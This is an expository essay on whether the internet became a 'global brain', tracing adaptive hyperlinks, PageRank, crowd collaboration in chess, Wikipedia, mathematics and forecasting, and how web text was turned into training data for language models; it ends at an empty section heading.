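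Critics told Bollen and Heylighen that rewarding popular links would favour conventional ideas. They answered that mostly specialists visit specialised pages, so the links on a page about physics would reflect the choices of people who know some physics. Their answer is reasonable, but it assumes that readers click honestly. The volunteers of 1995 had nothing to gain from a strong link between "mind" and "thought", but the owner of an online shop would have had reason to pay people, or write a program, to click repeatedly on links to the shop.

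### What companies built instead

A search company doesn't need to change the web, because it can copy the pages into its own index and calculate strengths there. Sergey Brin and Larry Page, the founders of Google, published their method for doing this, PageRank, in 1998. It scores a page by the number of links that lead to it and by the scores of the pages they come from. In one common form, the score of page *p* is

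*R*(*p*) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* × the sum of *R*(*q*)/*L*(*q*),

where the sum covers every page *q* that links to *p*. *L*(*q*) is the number of links on page *q*, *N* is the number of pages in the index, and *d* is usually 0.85. A page with a score of 0.06 and three links therefore offers each linked page a third of its score, or 0.02, which *d* reduces to 0.017. Since every score depends on others, a computer repeats the calculation until the scores settle.

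Like spreading activation, PageRank passes a quantity along links and adds up what arrives. But it relies on links that authors have written, and readers' choices do not affect it, so Heylighen called such methods static. They make good use of the web's existing structure but don't let it adapt to how people use it.

Collaborative filtering, which recommends things that people with similar tastes have chosen, came closer to his aim. Amazon was already suggesting books that buyers of a given book had also bought. Heylighen proposed measuring the strength of such a connection as the share of people who chose *y* that also chose *x*:

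*P*(*x* | *y*) = (number who chose both) / (number who chose *y*).

If 200 people bought an obscure book, 1,000 bought a bestseller and 50 bought both, the connection from the obscure book to the bestseller has a strength of 50/200, or 0.25. The strength in the other direction is only 50/1,000, or 0.05. As in the experiments, people's ordinary behaviour sets the strengths. But the connections belong to one shop and link its goods.

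For a time, the company Alexa offered something like learned links for the whole web. Its list of related pages appeared in the Netscape and Internet Explorer browsers, beside the page a reader was visiting. Alexa did not publish its method. Amazon bought the company in 1999 and closed it in 2022.

### Thirteen months of clicks

Of the methods in wide use, search ranking trained on clicks is closest to the frequency rule. Much of the public evidence about it comes from a US court case in which a federal judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising. Court findings quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* describe the data Google collects, including which result people click, how long they hover over a link, and how quickly they return from a page. The judge called such data "a critical input that directly improves"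 search quality at every stage.

Google trains one ranking system, Navboost, on 13 months of queries and clicks from users worldwide. Microsoft's Bing would need more than 17 years to receive as much data. Bollen and Heylighen's server had collected about ten thousand choices.

Google's records of quick returns resemble a safeguard that Bollen and Heylighen proposed in 1996. They suggested that a link should not be strengthened if the reader immediately went back, and that time spent on a page could be a sign of its quality. But Google mainly strengthens connections from queries to pages, whereas the 1996 rules would have strengthened links from one page to another. A reader who goes from one website to another without searching doesn't benefit from what Google has learned.

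Regulators now treat this data as a source of market power. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) explains a final judgment that requires Google to give qualified competitors some user data and index information. Both sides have appealed, and according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, they asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026.

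A European Commission decision of July 2026, set out in *Alphabet specification proceedings*, requires Google to offer anonymised data on queries, rankings, views and clicks to other search engines and to chatbots that search the web. Google must first remove usernames, exact times and search histories. A competitor could therefore count how often people who entered a certain query chose a certain page, as the frequency rule does, but could not follow one person from search to search, as transitivity would require. *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026) reports Google's objection that the anonymisation is insufficient.

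If both orders survive, several companies will have part of the data that one company has now, but the links on web pages will stay the same.

### Counting choices and correcting errors

Bollen and Heylighen criticised the web for lacking a loop that corrects errors, but their own rules did not include one. A click always added to a link's strength, whether the next page was helpful, useless or wrong. A link could weaken only relative to other links, when they gained more. Readers tend to choose from the top of a list, so part of a link's strength came from its position rather than its merit.

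A different kind of learning starts with a prediction and measures how wrong it was. In its simplest form,

change = learning rate × (actual outcome − predicted outcome).

If a program predicts that 90% of readers will choose a link and only 60% do, the frequency rule would add 60 for every hundred readers. The error-correcting rule would lower the prediction until it reached about 60%, after which the corrections would cancel out on average. For a single list of links, both rules may well produce the same order. The difference matters more when many adjustable numbers jointly determine each prediction, because correcting an error in one case then changes the predictions for similar cases.

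A table of clicks helps little with a question that nobody has asked before. Transitivity can extend the table, but only after somebody has followed a path. But a model trained to predict text can respond to a sentence that has never appeared before. Training corrects the model's prediction errors but not necessarily its factual ones, so the model can also learn mistakes that people often write down.

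### The dog question in 2026

The owner of a mirror-licking dog can now put the question to an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini in ordinary language. The assistant's model represents words as lists of numbers, and training has made the lists for "mirror" and "glass" similar because people use the two words in similar contexts. This similarity serves the purpose that Heylighen and Bollen had intended for weighted links. The assistant can answer from its parameters alone, or it can query a search engine, read some of the pages and base its answer on them. The European Commission notes that chatbots rely on search this way for recent information and accuracy.

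In 2012 Véronique Bécuwe-Bonnet and colleagues examined 19 dogs that licked surfaces excessively and found digestive disorders in 14 of them. *Pain and Problem Behavior in Cats and Dogs*, a veterinary review, describes a study of seven dogs that snapped at invisible flies. All seven had an underlying medical condition, often in the digestive system, and 86% improved with treatment. An assistant that finds these cases and connects them with the mirror can suggest that the owner ask a vet about the dog's stomach, though it may get the details wrong.

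Heylighen and Bollen imagined a nervous disease and a web that would infer the connection from published cases, whereas Bécuwe-Bonnet and colleagues found the digestive disorders by examining live dogs. But an owner can now get a relevant answer to a vaguely worded problem, as Heylighen and Bollen predicted in their 1996 paper.

In the 1996 design, the owner's search would also have strengthened links that the next owner could use. A conversation with an assistant adds no links to the web, and it improves later answers only if the company that runs the assistant keeps a record of it and uses that record for training.

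## Whether people joined by the internet became a superhuman collective

Vernor Vinge's 1993 forecast was about large networks "and their associated users", so it could come true even if the web's links never learned anything, with users doing the thinking and the network connecting them. His evidence was the "group mind" of the USENET discussion groups.

Two graduate students at Duke University, Tom Truscott and Jim Ellis, planned USENET in 1979. Each computer stored the messages it received and passed copies to its neighbours, so an administrator's question about a faulty mail program could reach thousands of others. Anyone who had seen the same fault could reply, and volunteers collected the most common answers into lists. In 1991 the Finnish student Linus Torvalds announced on a USENET newsgroup that he was writing a free operating system, and asked what features people wanted. Thousands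 of programmers have since worked on Linux, which now runs most of the world's web servers. Torvalds and a hierarchy of maintainers decide which changes to accept.

Vinge also saw that networked teams would need organising. He wanted software equivalent to "Rules of Order" that would keep a group focused and separate its members' expertise from their egos. He warned that in political meetings such software would only enforce the power of whoever wrote the rules.

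The philosopher Nick Bostrom set a much stricter standard for such groups in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects that vastly outperforms every current cognitive system across many very general domains. Current systems include companies, universities and states, so outperforming one clever person is not enough. The standard changes over time, and Bostrom allowed that humanity today might look nearly superintelligent by Stone Age standards. He also noted that a society could be more collectively intelligent without being wiser or better off.

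*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the book, explains that collectives do best at tasks people can split up and work on at the same time. Ten people searching the internet for one fact, however, would find it only a little sooner than one person would.

### Crowds at the chessboard

Chess is a hard test for a crowd because one bad move can ruin many good ones. In 1996 Anatoly Karpov easily beat an internet crowd that voted on its moves. So when Microsoft hosted a game between Garry Kasparov and the world in 1999, it recruited four young players to recommend moves and provided a bulletin board for discussion. The world team played whichever move got the most votes, and each pair of moves took two days. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part.

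The crowd's tenth move had not been played in any recorded game. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old adviser, had found it, and it gave Kasparov serious trouble. Amateurs, Russian grandmasters and people with chess programs contributed to a tree of possible continuations that Krush kept. On move 18 the other three advisers all preferred a different move, but hers won the vote by 43% to 35%. The voters followed her on every move from the 10th to the 50th. On the 51st they chose a different move from hers, and one player claimed to have voted many times for the move that won the vote. Kasparov won after 62 moves and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

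A much larger crowd did better in 2025, when it drew with Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess* that the 143,000 members cast 508,000 votes over 32 moves. That is about 16,000 votes a move, so on average only one member in nine voted on each move. Five coaches advised them. On move five, 35% of voters chose a bishop move that would have lost a piece, and it failed by only 700 votes. Later the members organised their discussion better and began listing moves that could lose the game.

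Other crowds have had mixed results, some of which appear in Paul, in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*.

| Year | Opponent | Crowd | Crowd's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Karpov | Internet voters | Lost |
| 1999 | Kasparov | Over 50,000 people | Lost |
| 2002 | Carlsen, aged 11 | Users of a Norwegian news site | Drew |
| 2014 | Carlsen | The Norwegian public | Lost |
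| 2024 | Viswanathan Anand | About 70,000 people | Lost |
| 2025 | Carlsen | 143,000 people | Drew |

Crowds on the website Chessgames.com beat grandmasters in slow games in the late 2000s, but the crowds could consult chess programs. IBM's computer Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, two years before 50,000 people playing together online failed to beat him. By 2025 an ordinary phone could run a program much stronger than Carlsen.

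Vinge had suggested chess tournaments for teams of people and computers. In 2005 two American amateurs with three computers won such a tournament against grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov attributed their win to their skill in managing the programs. But within about ten years, chess programs had become so strong that a human partner added little.

### Encyclopedias, proofs and proteins

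Wikipedia is the largest success of online collaboration. Its English edition, begun in 2001, has more than seven million articles. In 2005 the journal *Nature* asked experts to compare 42 science entries with those in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. They found 162 errors in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, whose publisher disputed the method. Wikipedia covers far more than any individual could write or update, but a specialist usually knows more about a single subject. The site's rules also forbid contributors to publish original research there.

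In *Glimpsing the Global Brain* (Heylighen and Wilson, 2021), Heylighen says such a large group coordinates its work through stigmergy, in which one agent leaves a trace that prompts others to act. A termite drops scented mud, the scent attracts other termites, and the heap grows into a mound without a plan. Similarly, a gap or mistake in an article prompts a reader to fix it.

Stigmergy explains how people find work on Wikipedia, but not how they settle disagreements or keep quality up. Sorin Matei and Brian Britt found that 1% of editors did about 77% of the work in Wikipedia's first ten years. In 2008 Aniket Kittur and Robert Kraut found that extra editors improved an article when they coordinated well, for instance by letting a small group do most of the writing, and made it worse when they didn't.

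The Polymath project applied the same openness to unsolved mathematics. In 2009 the British mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to look for a simpler proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. Roughly, the theorem says that in noughts and crosses with enough dimensions, nobody can fill a fixed share of the squares without completing a line. Within 37 days, 27 people had written about 800 comments and found the main ideas of a proof. The group was closer to an unusually open research seminar than to a crowd, and it included Gowers and Terence Tao, who had both won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

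A later Polymath project allows a direct comparison with individuals. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by no more than 70 million. Tao organised a group that reduced this figure to 4,680 within months. James Maynard, also working alone, then reduced it to 600 with a different method. The group used his method to reach 246. The group was very good at improving an existing idea, but the two largest advances began with individuals.

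Foldit, a computer game from the University of Washington, relied on people without scientific training. Players fold a protein on the screen and score more points as its estimated energy falls, because natural proteins tend to settle into low-energy shapes. In a 2010 test on ten proteins, the players did better than the laboratory's own program on five and about equally well on three. The next year, a team called the Contenders took three weeks to model an enzyme from a monkey virus. Specialists had tried and failed for more than a decade to determine the enzyme's structure, and they succeeded using the players' model.

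Foldit's players beat both the experts and the best software of the time at this task. The score showed them at once whether a change helped, and small teams shared their partial solutions. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a trained model, predicted the structures of most of the proteins in an international test about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. Researchers now mostly use such models for the predictions that the players once made.

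### The arithmetic of crowds

Some groups hardly need to discuss anything, because a computer can combine their answers. If people estimate a number, the squared error of their average follows an exact rule:

(crowd's error)² = average of (individual errors)² − variance of the guesses.

Suppose an ox weighs 540 kilograms and three people guess 480, 520 and 590. Their average guess is 530, so the crowd's squared error is 100. The individual squared errors are 3,600, 400 and 2,500, which average about 2,167. The variance, which measures how far the guesses spread around their own average, is about 2,067, and subtracting it from 2,167 leaves the crowd's 100. Under this rule, the crowd's squared error is never larger than the average individual squared error, though it can be larger than the best guesser's. In this example, the crowd also did better than its best guesser, whose squared error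 was 400.

The largest test of such methods was a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, ran from 2011 to 2015. Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues recruited thousands of volunteers to put probabilities on events such as elections and wars. They gave more weight to people with good records, then pushed the combined probability *p* away from 50%, using a formula of this type:

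*p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ).

With *a* set at 2, a combined forecast of 70% becomes 84%. The reasoning is that the volunteers are too cautious because each has only part of the evidence, and that they would be more confident if they could pool it all.

Tetlock reports that the project beat the tournament's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. The organisers also put the top 2% of forecasters into online teams, where they became even more accurate. But in the second year Doug Lorch, a retired programmer and one of about 2,800 volunteers, outperformed the formula that combined the forecasts. Nobody could have known beforehand that he would, so the combined forecast was still the better one to rely on.

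Markets combine opinions through prices. In 2017 Pavel Atanasov and colleagues compared a prediction market with polls of forecasters on the same events. The market was more accurate than a simple average of the polled forecasts, but less accurate than a formula that weighted and adjusted them. The organisers chose the questions and the scoring rules for both.

Averaging people's estimates works less well when they copy one another. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues in Zürich asked 144 students for factual estimates, such as the length of a border, and let them revise their answers over five rounds. When students saw other people's answers, their estimates converged and they became more confident, but their average did not become reliably more accurate.

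Joshua Becker and colleagues replied in 2017 with an experiment on more than a thousand people. When all participants had the same number of neighbours in a network, their average answer became more accurate, because people with good first answers changed them less. When everyone saw the answer of one central person, the group's answers moved towards that person's, whether or not it was right. Most large social networks are more like the second arrangement, since a few accounts have millions of followers.

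### Whether groups have a general intelligence

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this with a general factor. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues looked for the same pattern in groups. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as solving puzzles, brainstorming and making moral judgements. One factor accounted for about 43% of the variation between groups. It also predicted how well a group played draughts against a computer. The average intelligence of a group's members predicted this factor only weakly, as did the intelligence of its cleverest member. Groups scored higher if their members read other people's emotions well and took fairly equal turns to speak.

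A group may have an ability of its own that better organisation could raise. But in 2017 Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three experiments in which members' individual intelligence explained about 80% of the differences between groups. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data the same year and found little support for a single factor behind group performance.

Two reviews in 2021 left the question unsettled. Christoph Riedl and colleagues, including Woolley, combined data from 1,356 groups and found a general factor that depended more on how members worked together than on their individual skill. Luke Rowe and colleagues found that the factor correlated with performance on other group tasks at only 0.26 on average, and that most of the studies were too small to be reliable. They advised against accepting the factor until independent researchers had replicated the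 finding.

Even if the factor exists, the evidence for it comes from these groups, which had at most a handful of members. Five people sharing an hour equally can each speak for twelve minutes, but five million people would get about a thousandth of a second each.

### Lanier's objection

The best-known attack on online collectives is *Digital Maoism*, a 2006 essay by the American computer scientist Jaron Lanier. He argued that treating the internet as an entity with something to say devalues the individuals who write and think. He used Wikipedia as an example, and also criticised websites that ranked news by popularity for removing the author's voice and the context that helps a reader judge a claim.

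Lanier accepted that crowds are good at some things, such as setting prices. He argued that they do best when they don't choose their own questions, when a simple result shows whether an answer is good, and when capable individuals filter their work. Foldit and the forecasting tournament, which came later, both fit this description.

Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, replied that its contributors did not believe in an all-wise collective. Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, who had studied Wikipedia's editing history, pointed to the long discussions and agreed rules behind the articles. Kevin Kelly, who had forecast a global mind, agreed that a hive mind was stupid by itself but thought it could achieve a lot with a little top-down direction.

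These replies defend Wikipedia well, but they stress the individuals and institutions that Lanier said people were forgetting. In his later book *You Are Not a Gadget*, quoted in Backreaction's *Collective Intelligence* (2010), he wrote that a supposedly scientific movement around the noosphere "starts to look like a religion rather quickly".

### Rivalry, attention and falsehood

Ants can cooperate closely partly because most workers do not reproduce, so their genes spread only if the colony does well. In *The Global Superorganism*, Heylighen (2007) draws on his 1995 work with Donald Campbell to argue that people have mixed feelings about serving a society because they have their own children and careers. He likens humanity to sponges and slime moulds, whose cells can live together or alone. Online, rivalry takes the form of paid reviews, stuffed ballots and companies editing their own encyclopedia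 entries.

Attention is scarce even among people who want to cooperate. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ*, written in 2000, Heylighen estimated that a person can attend to no more than a few dozen messages a day. In the Carlsen game, 143,000 players posted more than 30,000 comments, which would have taken one person more than 125 hours to read at 15 seconds each.

A participant in the reading group on Bostrom's book argued that the same limit holds back science. More researchers read more papers in total, but most of the reading goes to a few well-known papers. Another participant, who had worked on graphene, thought the main problem was that earlier researchers had already done the easy experiments. Each explanation fits the slowing of progress, and both could be true.

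Important work can also go unexamined even when anyone can inspect it. In 2014 researchers reported Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the free software that encrypted much of the web. It had been in the public code for about two years.

False information spreads through the same channels as the truth, often faster. Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral studied about 126,000 stories shared on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. The main cause was that human users passed on false stories more readily, perhaps because those stories were more surprising.

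Community Notes, a system on the same network, now called X, tries to organise a crowd against this. Users write corrections and rate one another's. The program then models each rating as

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

If only people on one political side like a note, the last term accounts for their support and the note's helpfulness stays low. Support from both sides raises its helpfulness, which generally must reach at least 0.4 for the note to appear. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues found in 2025 that once a note appeared, reposts were about 46% lower than they would otherwise have been. But many notes appear only after most of a post's spread has already happened.

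### A global brain without an awakening

Heylighen's later position avoids many of these objections because it doesn't require a sudden change. He founded the Global Brain Institute in Brussels in 2012 with money from the Yuri Milner Foundation. *The Global Brain as a model of the future information society* (Heylighen and Lenartowicz, 2017) describes the global brain as a distributed intelligence. Heylighen calls it "a type of process" and says it has no central controller, just as a brain has no small person inside controlling it.

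Treating intelligence as a matter of degree is reasonable. A child doesn't begin thinking on a particular day, and a society could also become more capable gradually. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Chinese scientists and an Australian colleague put the virus's genome online, and the American company Moderna settled on a vaccine design two days later. Science done this way is faster than any isolated laboratory could be. Heylighen considers science the best example of global coordination.

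The biologist David Sloan Wilson disagreed with him in their 2021 conversation. Wilson sees superorganisms in the best-run nations and companies, but at the global scale he sees only a few so far, such as the International Space Station. He called the world's joint response to the pandemic very feeble. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a vaccine dose.

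Heylighen and Wilson disagree about how coordination arises. Heylighen thinks that if people keep adjusting to their neighbours, order can spread through the whole system, as it does in a market. Wilson replies that parts that each pursue their own advantage can settle into a stable but miserable arrangement, like a primate troop controlled by bullies. He believes that some process must select changes for their effect on the whole.

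Any busy internet has some intelligence distributed across it, so the definition alone cannot settle whether its users became a superhuman collective. Heylighen also made more specific predictions, which can be proved wrong. In 2000 he thought it very unlikely that the global brain would split into rival systems. He expected the network to make global consensus easier and to make it harder for authoritarian governments to plan suppression or war. In 2007 he forecast a worldwide consensus about values and standards.

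The evidence so far is mostly against these predictions. China blocks many foreign services and has its own equivalents, and Russia has blocked Facebook and Instagram since 2022. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 deliberate internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. In 2025 Freedom House, which rates countries' political freedom, reported that internet freedom had declined for the fifteenth consecutive year. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its records began in 1946.

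Heylighen told Wilson that the news exaggerates failure, and that United Nations development reports show almost everything improving each year. But the United Nations' own index of human development, which is calculated by one method each year and does not depend on news coverage, fell in 2020 and again in 2021, its first consecutive falls. He could still answer that these are setbacks in a long rise, since he expected less successful blocs to open up eventually. Because he gave no date for this, almost no evidence could refute that answer.

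A better test would choose difficult tasks in advance and compare networked groups with the best institutions that work without open participation. If the gradual version is right, the networked groups' lead should grow as more people join and their tools improve. A lead that stayed flat or shrank over many tasks and years would count against that version.

A respondent to Heylighen in *Dialogue 11.1* (2015) raised another possibility, that individual AI systems would become superintelligent and dominant before a global brain could develop. The abstract of Heylighen (2013), in *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence*, had instead attributed superhuman intelligence to all people and artefacts together, connected by the internet, and not to a single AI system.

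Many programmers now put their questions to trained models instead of the kind of group that Vinge admired on USENET. Many had earlier moved to Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site that opened in 2008. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that activity there fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable sites, in the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Users posted around 200,000 questions a month at the site's peak, but fewer than 5,000 a month by the end of 2025.

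## How the internet became the material for trained models

Many programmers now consult trained models instead of Stack Overflow, but those models learned partly from the site. AI companies copied its questions and answers, along with much of the public web, and adjusted programs until those programs could predict how such text continues. The models learned from what people had written online, but this learning took place in the companies' data centres.

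### More text beats better methods

In the 1990s, researchers who wanted computers to handle language mostly looked for better methods, and tested them on a million words or fewer. In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft Research instead trained several existing methods on up to a billion words. They chose the simple task of picking the right word from a set that people confuse, such as "principal" and "principle". Any well-edited text already contains the answers, so nobody had to label examples by hand. Accuracy was still rising at a billion words, by a roughly constant amount for each tenfold increase in text, and the amount of text mattered more than the choice of method.

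Three Google researchers, Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, made the general case for learning from web text in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009). They compared the Brown Corpus, a carefully prepared collection of a million words from the 1960s, with Google's word counts from a trillion words of web pages. The web text was full of spelling mistakes and broken sentences, but it was a million times larger and so included far more rare expressions. They also noticed that computers did best at tasks that people already did every day and left records of, such as translation. The web contains records of many such tasks, including explaining things, correcting other people and solving problems.

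### Photographs and their captions

Images required more human help at first. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues introduced ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, in 2009. They searched the web for pictures of thousands of things, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check that each picture matched its label. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries took part, and the collection grew to 14 million images.

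In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto used 1.2 million of these images to train a neural network, a program made of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. In that year's ImageNet contest, the network's five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of test images, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. Neural networks were decades old, but earlier researchers had lacked both this many labelled pictures and graphics chips fast enough to train a network on them.

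In 2021, OpenAI trained a model called CLIP without paid labellers, using 400 million images collected from the internet with the text that accompanied them. CLIP turns each image and each text into a list of numbers. Training took 32,768 pairs at a time and adjusted the model so that an image's numbers became more like those of its own text and less like those of the other 32,767 texts. To label a new photograph, a user has CLIP compare it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and takes the closest match. On ImageNet's test, CLIP matched the accuracy of a well-known network trained on 1.28 million labelled examples, without using any of those examples.

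### From a web page to a prediction

The developer of a language model first needs copies of web pages. Some companies run their own crawlers, programs that follow links and save the pages they find. Many also use Common Crawl, a non-profit founded in 2007 that gives its copies away. Its archive holds over 300 billion pages from 19 years, according to the organisation's own description, reproduced in beSpacific's *Common Crawl*. Common Crawl collected 2.16 billion pages for its October 2026 release. Most of the stored material is code for layout and other functions. In Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), the extracted text files take up about 7% as much space as the full pages, with both compressed.

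The collected text is then filtered. For GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI began with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl and kept 570 gigabytes, about an eightieth. It removed near-duplicates and used a program that scored pages by their resemblance to text of known quality. Part of that reference text was WebText, which OpenAI had collected for GPT-2 a year earlier. WebText contained pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to in posts with at least three points, so readers' votes helped decide what the model learned from. Francis Heylighen and Johan Bollen had wanted readers' choices to strengthen links between pages, but OpenAI used such choices to select text and discarded the links.

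OpenAI then mixed the filtered pages with smaller collections, and used the smaller ones more heavily than their size alone would justify.

| Source of GPT-3's training text | Tokens available | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered Common Crawl | 410 billion | 60% |
| An enlarged WebText | 19 billion | 22% |
| Two collections of books | 67 billion | 16% |
| English Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% |

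Training used 300 billion tokens in all. It went through Wikipedia about three times but covered less than half of the filtered crawl.

Before training, a program splits the text into pieces called tokens. A common method starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair until it has a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 or 100,000 tokens. Frequent words become single tokens, while a rare word may take three or four.

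Then the model practises prediction. Suppose a page contains the sentence "The dog licked the mirror", and the model has processed the first four words. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. To keep the example small, say that only three tokens have any chance: "plate" with 60%, "bowl" with 30% and "mirror" with 10%. The size of the mistake, called the loss, is

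loss = −ln(probability given to the token that came next).

A probability of 10% gives a loss of 2.30. If the model had given "mirror" 20%, the loss would have been 1.61. Training pushes each score in proportion to

(1 if the token came next, otherwise 0) − predicted probability.

So the score for "mirror" goes up in proportion to 0.9, and the scores for "plate" and "bowl" go down in proportion to 0.6 and 0.3. Bollen and Heylighen's links lacked this error-correcting rule. The computer works backwards through the network to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, then changes each one slightly.

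A model learns facts and grammar by predicting text, without anyone programming them in separately. It will make smaller errors in continuing "The capital of France is" if its parameters encode the answer, and the same applies to the next line of a proof or a computer program. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states in its *Model training notice* that its models do not store text as a database does or consult the original data after training. Models can still reproduce some passages word for word, especially ones that appeared many times in the corpus.

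### Human ratings and checkable answers

A model trained only by this process continues text, which is not always useful. Given a question, it may produce a list of similar questions, because web pages often contain such lists. OpenAI described a remedy in 2022. About 40 contractors wrote answers for a model to imitate and ranked the model's own answers. OpenAI trained a second model to predict the rankings, then trained the first to produce answers that the second scored highly. Contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

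Ratings are expensive, and people can prefer a convincing answer to a correct one. For mathematics and programming, companies now also use tasks whose answers a computer can check. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding. Each specialist was trained first on good examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training favours the ones that earn a reward. DeepSeek then trained a single model to reproduce the specialists' behaviour.

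The company's method compares several attempts at the same task. Each attempt receives

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

If a model tries a problem eight times and gets two answers right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, which is about +1.73 for the right answers and −0.58 for the wrong ones. Training makes the steps that led to right answers more likely and the steps that led to wrong answers less likely. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, so developers need problems that the model solves only some of the time.

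### Eighty thousand years of reading

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that many large models had been trained on too little text for their size. For a fixed amount of computing, they recommended about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two. Companies later went well beyond 20, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run.

The table below shows how training corpora grew. GPT-2's figure is a rough conversion from 40 gigabytes at 0.24 tokens per byte, the rate *What Survives a Loop?* (2026) uses for English prose. The sizes for Llama and Qwen come from *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026). The last column assumes three quarters of a word per token and a person who reads 250 words a minute, 24 hours a day.

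| Model | Year | Tokens | Years of nonstop reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | About 10 billion | 55 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 300 billion | 1,700 |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | 1.8 trillion | 10,000 |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 15.6 trillion | 89,000 |
| Qwen2.5 | 2024 | 18 trillion | 103,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion | 188,000 |

Fifteen trillion tokens is about 11.25 trillion words. Reading them nonstop at 250 words a minute would take 45 billion minutes, or more than 85,000 years. The models also learn less efficiently than children, since a child learns to speak well from perhaps a hundred million words, about a hundred-thousandth as many.

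About half of Llama 3's training corpus was general knowledge, a quarter was mathematics and reasoning, 17% was computer code and 8% was text in languages other than English.

The leading American companies disclose much less. European Union law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they need only give sizes in broad ranges, partly to protect trade secrets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* gives the highest range for text, more than 10 trillion tokens. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, a comparison of 11 such filings from July 2026, lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro and an open model with only three billion parameters in the same range.

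Outsiders also cannot tell which pages a company used. The AI Accountability Lab, a Dublin research group, had found 39 public summaries by August 2026 and judged that 20 more were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Most developers named Common Crawl without giving the version, and none listed the websites they had crawled themselves. Common Crawl is the only large public dataset that OpenAI described for an earlier model, according to the lab's *GPT-5.5*.

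### How the result differs from the forecast

Models made this way now outperform human experts at some tasks. OpenAI reports in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that in October 2026 its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. That month Microsoft AI published *Building Medical Superintelligence*, in which its AI system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials.

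Engineers chose the network structure of these models, the corpus, the quantity to predict and the rewards, and they started and stopped the training. Some of the results were still unplanned. OpenAI did not write translation rules into GPT-3, but a user could show it a few translated sentences and get a passable translation of the next one. This involves some emergence, as in John Hopfield's model of memory, but it happened inside a trained program, and the internet's routers and cables only delivered the data.

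Peter Russell, Vernor Vinge and Kevin Kelly wrote of a mind spread over the world's computers, whereas the leading models are trained in data centres. A company owns each model and decides who may use it. Some companies, including DeepSeek, let anyone download their models' parameters, but they still decided how to make those models.

Most trained models also stop learning when training ends. Kelly thought the web's great advantage as a learner was that nobody switched it off. A chatbot may answer millions of people a day without any change to its parameters, even when it uses earlier messages in a conversation or pages it looks up. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* that leading language models cost so much to train that companies update them only at long intervals.

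What people type this month can affect a model released next year, because some developers train on data from their users. In Maynard's comparison, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all report doing this. Anthropic uses conversations from people who have agreed to it, according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*.

### Forecasts that came close

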